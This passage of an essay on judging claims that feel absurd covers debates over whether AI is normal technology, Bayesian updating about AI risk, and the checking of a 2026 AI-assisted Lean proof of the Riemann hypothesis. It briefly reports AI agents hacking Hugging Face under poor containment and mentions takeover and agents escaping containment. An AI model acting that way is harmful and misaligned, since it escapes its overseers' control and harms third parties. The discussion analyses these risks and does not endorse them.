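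The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most thorough reply to the essay, but it hardly touches on psychology. One of its authors is Scott Alexander, the blogger who had found Neom absurd. It argues that the boldest adopters determine how fast a technology spreads, rather than the cautious hospitals that buy sepsis tools. Doctors now consult chatbots without waiting for their hospitals. In a study the paper cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

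Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys must have reached different doctors or asked about different things, and neither percentage measures how often doctors follow the AI's advice.

The deeper disagreement is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the usual obstacles to adoption would hardly slow them. The resulting systems could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the important bottlenecks lie outside the AI and that a better design can't overcome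 them.

Alexander and his colleagues also deny that human ability marks a natural ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Alexander and his colleagues reply that size can't either, since a snake may be longer than a person but thinner, but a jumbo jet is still plainly bigger than both. As for control, ordinary security is good enough against ordinary criminals but not against a determined intelligence agency, and the AI Futures Project expects a hostile superintelligence to be more like the agency.

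*AI is Not Normal Technology* questions the comparison with electricity. It argues that slow adoption shows how institutions behave, not what kind of technology they are adopting. Earlier technologies gave human minds better tools, whereas AI may replace those minds. It also objects to comparing AI only with people who use AI, because every improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the person. Chess players made the same comparison after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, who long maintained that a human with a computer could beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the human added nothing to the computer's play.

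Past technologies are still evidence, but there are only a few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor name electricity, computers and the internet as technologies that took decades to transform the economy. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a few cases, gives a chance of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, that the next such technology will also take decades. This estimate is crude because it assumes that AI belongs in the same class, which is the point in dispute. Even so, it would support slow change as the median outcome and leave a 20% chance of something else, which is far too high to call absurd.

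In its reply, the AI Futures Project draws a similar lesson from Covid. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the rising case numbers, with "base-raters", who expected the world to go on much as usual even if they couldn't say exactly why. The growthers were right. The project admits that this example is hand-picked and that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It asks only that people who are very uncertain about a danger not act as if they were sure they were safe.

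### Is every view of the future strange?

Schwitzgebel argued that people can't reject a theory of mind merely for being bizarre, because every serious theory is bizarre. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, applied similar reasoning to history in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021). He argued that advanced AI could cause an explosion of productivity this century, after which people or their digital descendants could spread through the galaxy. He admitted that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, and that its strangeness had kept him sceptical for years.

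He then considered two alternatives. On a "conservative" view, humanity will settle the galaxy, but only in 500 years, or perhaps 100,000. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so 100,000 years is less than a thousandth of 1% of its history, too little to see on a chart. People alive today would still be among the very first of an enormous number of people. On a "skeptical" view, the settlement never happens. Karnofsky put the combined chance of the various possible reasons for this at more than 50%, but thought it would take wild confidence to rule settlement out.

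Settling space looks feasible, yet the galaxy appears empty. If intelligent life is extremely rare, humanity is in an extraordinary position whatever it does next.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel gave the best reply, in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He pointed out that some futures are much wilder than others, even if all are wild to some degree. The strangeness of the alternatives also doesn't remove the suspicion that someone who believes they live at the most important time in history has made a mistake. How far to trust such a belief depends on how likely a person is to reason badly about their place in history, and on how likely they would be to reach this belief if they reasoned badly and if they reasoned well.

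Suppose people reason badly about this 10% of the time, and 5% of those who do conclude that their own century is the most important. Bad reasoning then produces the belief in 0.5% of cases. Karnofsky put the prior probability that a given century is the most important at less than one in 10 million. If the probability were exactly one in 10 million, and everyone who reasoned well recognised the right century, only about one in 56,000 people who held the belief would be correct.

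Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that the conservative view also places people at a wildly improbable time. A sceptic who retreats to that view therefore has to accept both a flaw in Karnofsky's argument and an almost equally unlikely coincidence. To avoid the coincidence, the sceptic would have to deny that humanity could ever reach the stars, not just question when AI will arrive.

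Garfinkel then tried to quantify this. A reasonable person might give at least a 20% chance that the most important century falls within the next 10,000 years and, if it does, a 1% chance that it is this one. The prior is then 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2%. With the same error rates as before, about 26% of the people who believe they live in the most important century would be correct.

So Karnofsky's argument can greatly weaken an objection based on strangeness, but only for someone who accepts that 20%. Merely saying that we live in "wild times" weakens the objection much less. As *The Wild and Wacky Claims* points out, a strange general situation makes a particular strange event more likely only if the two are connected. Karnofsky agreed that the conservative view is significantly less wild than his own, but didn't think that moving from that view to his should require an inordinate amount of proof.

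All this has little bearing on the next few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will follow the world they describe, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not usefully have tried to predict computers. AI could spread as slowly as electricity for 30 years, and humanity could still eventually settle the galaxy.

### What had happened by 2026

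The economy has mostly behaved as the normal-technology view predicts. In May, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whom Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to surpass. Narayanan adds in his slides that this doesn't seem to be because of anything radiologists are known to do better than AI, which suggests that a job can survive even when a machine can do its main task.

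This evidence only weakly distinguishes the two sides. The AI Futures Project expects the major changes to follow AI self-improvement, so its forecast also roughly implies an ordinary economy in early 2026. A large jump in productivity would have been much stronger evidence against the normal-technology view than its absence is in favour of it.

Programming has changed faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed how much hand-written software AI products still needed. They could reply that programmers can easily test code before anyone relies on it, so AI should spread quickly in programming and slowly in medicine or law.

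Some evidence counts against the prediction about forecasting. The same reply cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models already do better than the median member of the public, and its projection that they will match superforecasters by mid-2027. It also cites a persuasion experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, beat people in most one-on-one debates. Changing someone's mind in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests, so this isn't yet a counterexample to the prediction about persuasion.

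Mathematics is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, but in 2026 it solved hundreds of open problems that specialists had failed to solve. They can still point out that research on drugs or economic policy, unlike proofs, has to wait for experiments on people.

Both sides can also cite as evidence the incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's experimental agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Newport blames negligence. He says OpenAI took a common technology, removed its restrictions and ran it with poor containment in the hope of doing well on a hacking test. That fits the idea of AI as a tool that people can handle well or badly. But Narayanan and Kapoor had expected market forces to encourage careful control, and by Newport's account the race towards superintelligence encouraged carelessness.

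Self-improvement would be a much stronger test. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives it a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in capabilities is not by itself a reason to doubt their view, but they acknowledge in a note to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

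## How should a reader weigh an argument whose conclusion feels absurd?

Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* gives three circumstances in which trusting the feeling of absurdity becomes a bias: when the reader knows the laws that govern the outcome, has abstract evidence about it, or is judging a subject whose surface patterns won't last.

### When to overrule the feeling

Yudkowsky thought calculation should strictly override appearances when the governing laws are known, and his example was the helium balloon. A balloon 30 cm across holds about 14 litres, so it displaces about 17 grams of air. The helium inside weighs about 2.4 grams and the rubber perhaps 3. The air therefore pushes the balloon up about three times as hard as gravity pulls it down, and it rises. "Strictly" is too strong for longer calculations, which may contain mistakes. A person who can't do the calculation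 also has to rely on someone else's word.

Yudkowsky's example of abstract evidence is a set of studies showing that marginal spending on medicine has no net effect. People may reject this finding because it seems to contradict the common belief that medicine cures. Yudkowsky would call that absurdity bias, but part of the conflict comes from overlooking the word "marginal". Medicine as a whole could save many lives even if the last tenth of the spending achieved nothing. A study may also find no effect because it was too small to detect one.

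The stronger such evidence is, the more it should change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that the extra spending is useless, and a study would find no benefit 80% of the time if the claim were true but 16% of the time if the spending helped. The likelihood ratio is 5, so one study finding no benefit should raise the estimate to about 36%, and a second, independent one to about 74%. A reader who still thinks the claim is probably false after one such study is therefore not biased, unless their estimate has stayed at 10%.

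Yudkowsky says the surface rules of life are unstable and change over 50 years. A commenter replied that he was assuming he knew which aspects of reality stay stable and for how long, which is a hard question. AI mathematics has recently changed within months. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus projected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, for the 2040s. By November the projection was about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters don't update their numbers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner guest asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, the night before the proof was announced.

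People can also overcorrect. On prediction markets, the estimated chance that someone would settle whether P = NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low but calls the jump an overreaction. Someone who learns that an old rule of thumb has stopped working has reason to be less confident, but doesn't yet have a replacement for it.

### Every argument stops somewhere

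Scott Alexander quotes these three conditions in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* and agrees with them, but thinks they help only in the rare case where somebody else supplies clear facts. A person thinking alone still has to decide when to stop investigating.

Alexander doubts that anyone can do without the heuristic. Suppose he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. The calculation would count against Neom only if the Saudis couldn't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else, and he would be assuming they couldn't because the alternative seemed absurd. He could support that assumption by studying Saudi building costs, but he would then be assuming that the Saudis had no amazing secret construction technology, again because the idea seemed absurd. Alexander concludes that although it is closed-minded to question no assumptions, everyone has to trust intuition at some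 point because questioning all of them would never end.

He suggests that writers trace an argument back only to the first premise that readers accept. He expected his readers to find Neom ridiculous, so he felt free to mock it. The rule doesn't help where people disagree. When he was young, he read a book full of pseudoscientific studies of extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals, but found only sceptics calling the idea absurd. He also worries that readers who already doubted Neom will count his mockery as further evidence, even though he had the same first impression they did.

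The regress is a good reason not to give up the heuristic altogether, but some stopping points are much better than others. "There is no such secret" is a safer premise than "nobody could build that", because hiding a revolutionary building technology would require thousands of engineers to keep quiet. Alexander's example of getting it wrong is a man who hears about evolution and refuses to think further because he is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans, which is the very point in dispute.

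Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. One is calibration practice, which means making predictions and counting how often they come true. If a third of the things someone gives a 1% chance happen, that person is dismissing ideas too soon. It can take many predictions to find this out, because if 10% of the claims someone calls absurd come true, there is still a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the first 20 will.

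He also suggests that readers listen when someone they trust challenges their dismissal of an idea, though he considers it cowardly to leave it to others to catch one's errors. He recommends that they occasionally do a thorough check of something that seems certain. Most checks will find nothing, but if everybody made them, somebody would find the beliefs that people had wrongly taken for granted.

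Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why a claim came to one's attention. Nobody needs to consider whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nothing pointed to that number. Neom deserved more thought because the Saudi government said it was possible. To dismiss it, Alexander had to explain why a government would waste $500 billion on an absurd idea, and he attributed it to the king's megalomania and other people's fear of dissenting.

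Anthropic's model Claude skipped this step when asked to forecast whether the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window. It gave a probability of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz writes that Claude's biggest error, which it later acknowledged, was failing to treat the question as a sign that a proof might already exist.

Alexander admits that his explanation of Neom is close to *Bulverism*, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why opponents believe something instead of showing that they are wrong. He hates such arguments and says they always fail. One problem is that people can easily invent a bad motive for almost any claim. Even an accurate account of the king's motives only removes the announcement as evidence for Neom, without giving any evidence against Neom.

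### When to leave a good argument unanswered

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander defends people who refuse to be persuaded by arguments they can't answer. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, and others to a change in the earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they contradicted each other, so at least three of the four had to be wrong. He decided he was gullible about ancient history and accepted what archaeology professors said.

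Scott Alexander uses the term *epistemic learned helplessness* for declining to evaluate arguments because one knows one can't do it reliably. He justifies it by Bayes' theorem. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to a person as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true (the likelihood ratio is 1), and the person should keep their prior belief.

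Alexander goes further than this justification allows when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person was right. Someone who keeps a prior of 2% still gives the conclusion a 2% chance. Most people also have some ability to tell good arguments from bad. If 60% of true arguments and 40% of false ones would convince someone, being convinced should raise their estimate from 2% to about 3%. They would still reject the conclusion for most purposes, but enough further evidence could change their mind.

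A commenter, a law student who had researched the history of eugenics, wrote that nearly everyone involved, up to the US Supreme Court, had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, whom the student considered wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so nobody can say whether he saw a flaw in the arguments or just refused to accept their conclusion. The case shows that rejecting a convincing argument can turn out well, but the student chose it because it did.

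People who reject arguments because the conclusions feel absurd also reject surprising conclusions that are true. Someone who grew up among believers in astrology could use the same reasoning to reject the claim that astrology doesn't work. Alexander approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until reviewers have examined them, because an estimated 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. If 80% are wrong, a doctor who ignores 100 new studies avoids 80 mistakes, but patients have to wait for 20 real discoveries.

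Alexander concedes that only people without this helplessness can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He therefore sees the helplessness as a useful safeguard for most people, and limits his own to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

### Allowing now for a feeling that will come later

Some claims feel absurd only while what they describe seems remote. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first heard about the danger from AI in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later accepted the argument, but it still didn't feel real to him. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he describes becoming more worried at a gut level as new language models appeared, although he had expected them to improve quickly. He thinks he should have been more worried earlier.

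The rule behind this is simple. If H is a claim and E is something a person may learn later, then:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The probability a person gives a claim now must equal the average of the probabilities they may give it later, weighted by how likely each is. Yudkowsky calls this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His essay describes witch-hunters who took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled, and said the devil had detained her if she stayed. If both outcomes had pointed to guilt, the accusers could have raised their estimate before she did either.

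In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their present estimate should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. A person who can't yet feel the danger might guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, which would make their present estimate 18%. If their estimate will actually rise to 50% when they see it, 18% is too low.

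The rule also limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. No one should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will grow to *x* times its current value. Suppose someone at 1% thought they had a 20% chance of later reaching 10%. Even if they dropped to zero in every other case, their average future probability would be 2%, so they should already be at 2% or more.

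In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These estimates imply that if such AI did arrive, he would on average put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

A change in belief can be predictable in direction without being a mistake. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the boat will pass a sign a mile ahead. The boat will probably pass no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%, but the 20% chance that it passes one and the risk falls to zero keeps the average at 8%. But Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, notes that someone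 who updates by Bayes' theorem in separate steps can never be sure that their probability will at some point be higher than it is now.

Sceptics who say what evidence would change their minds can check their current estimate against the chance of that evidence appearing. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago he and many colleagues considered an AI takeover a fantasy. They said it would be time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium Prize Problems. A sceptic who would have put the danger at 30% after seeing such signs could put it below 0.1% beforehand only if they gave the signs less than about a 1 in 300 chance of ever appearing. Aaronson now says he was wrong, and criticises people who respond to each new achievement by demanding another.

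He changed his mind because of events in the news. A change of feeling that wasn't prompted by news may mean nothing. People with a phobia of flying know that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but Carlsmith agrees that they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Their fear isn't evidence, because it would be just as strong on a safe plane as on one that is about to crash. If an event seems more plausible only because someone has pictured it several times, that isn't evidence either.

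Cases are harder when closeness helps people use what they already know. Carlsmith trusts a soldier at the front to understand what a casualty is, even if a journalist has the more accurate count. For AI, he generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more. But he thinks this has to work both ways, so if AI feels less frightening up close, that counts too. He also warns against defending an old estimate for the sake of consistency. Someone who sees that their estimate was far too low should say "oops" and change it.

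### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. The proof is correct, but that morning the announcement looked like many earlier false ones.

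A reader could begin by asking what made the claim seem strange. Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to accepting proofs that people can't understand. That is a serious complaint about what mathematicians gain from the result, but a theorem isn't false because its proof is hard to read. Readers do lose one way of finding errors, so they have to rely more on other checks. AI's role was no longer a good reason for doubt either, since AI had already solved hundreds of open problems.

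The resemblance to earlier failures was a better reason for doubt, and it belongs in the base rate. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Credentials had not done much to prevent errors. Louis de Branges announced a proof in 2004, and his former student Xian-Jin Li, who had helped find counterexamples to de Branges's approach, announced another in 2008. Elwes (2008), in *Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote at the time that Li's proof would probably not hold up. If there had been 300 earlier claims, all false, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next one a 1 in 302 chance of being correct, or about 0.3%.

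The next step is to ask how often a false proof would pass the same checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code without errors on the first day, according to his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But code can compile and still prove a different statement or exploit a bug in Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike that year in bugs found in Lean's core and other checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner hadn't seen an AI agent exploit one unless somebody had told it to try.

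By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had answered both worries. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the standard, expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

The table shows how a reader who starts from the base rate would weigh a proof. The figures in the middle column are guesses, and probably overstate the chance that a false proof passes each check. A correct proof would pass every check.

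| What the reader has learned | Chance that a false proof gets past this stage | Chance that the proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's announcement | – | 0.3% |
| Outsiders have compiled the code | 1 in 100 | 25% |
| The statement matches and other checkers accept the proof | 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% |

Finally, the reader should allow for a flaw in this reasoning, such as a weakness that all the checks share. For a safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests allowing a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error. Suppose the reader puts the chance of such a flaw at 1 in 100 and falls back on 25% if the later checks are worthless. The result is 0.99 × 99.7% + 0.01 × 25%, or about 99%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the allowance, which is probably too large for a proof that so many programs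 have checked. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence.

Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo's manuscript looked much more like a proof than 17 million lines of code did, so a reader who judged by appearances would have chosen the wrong one.
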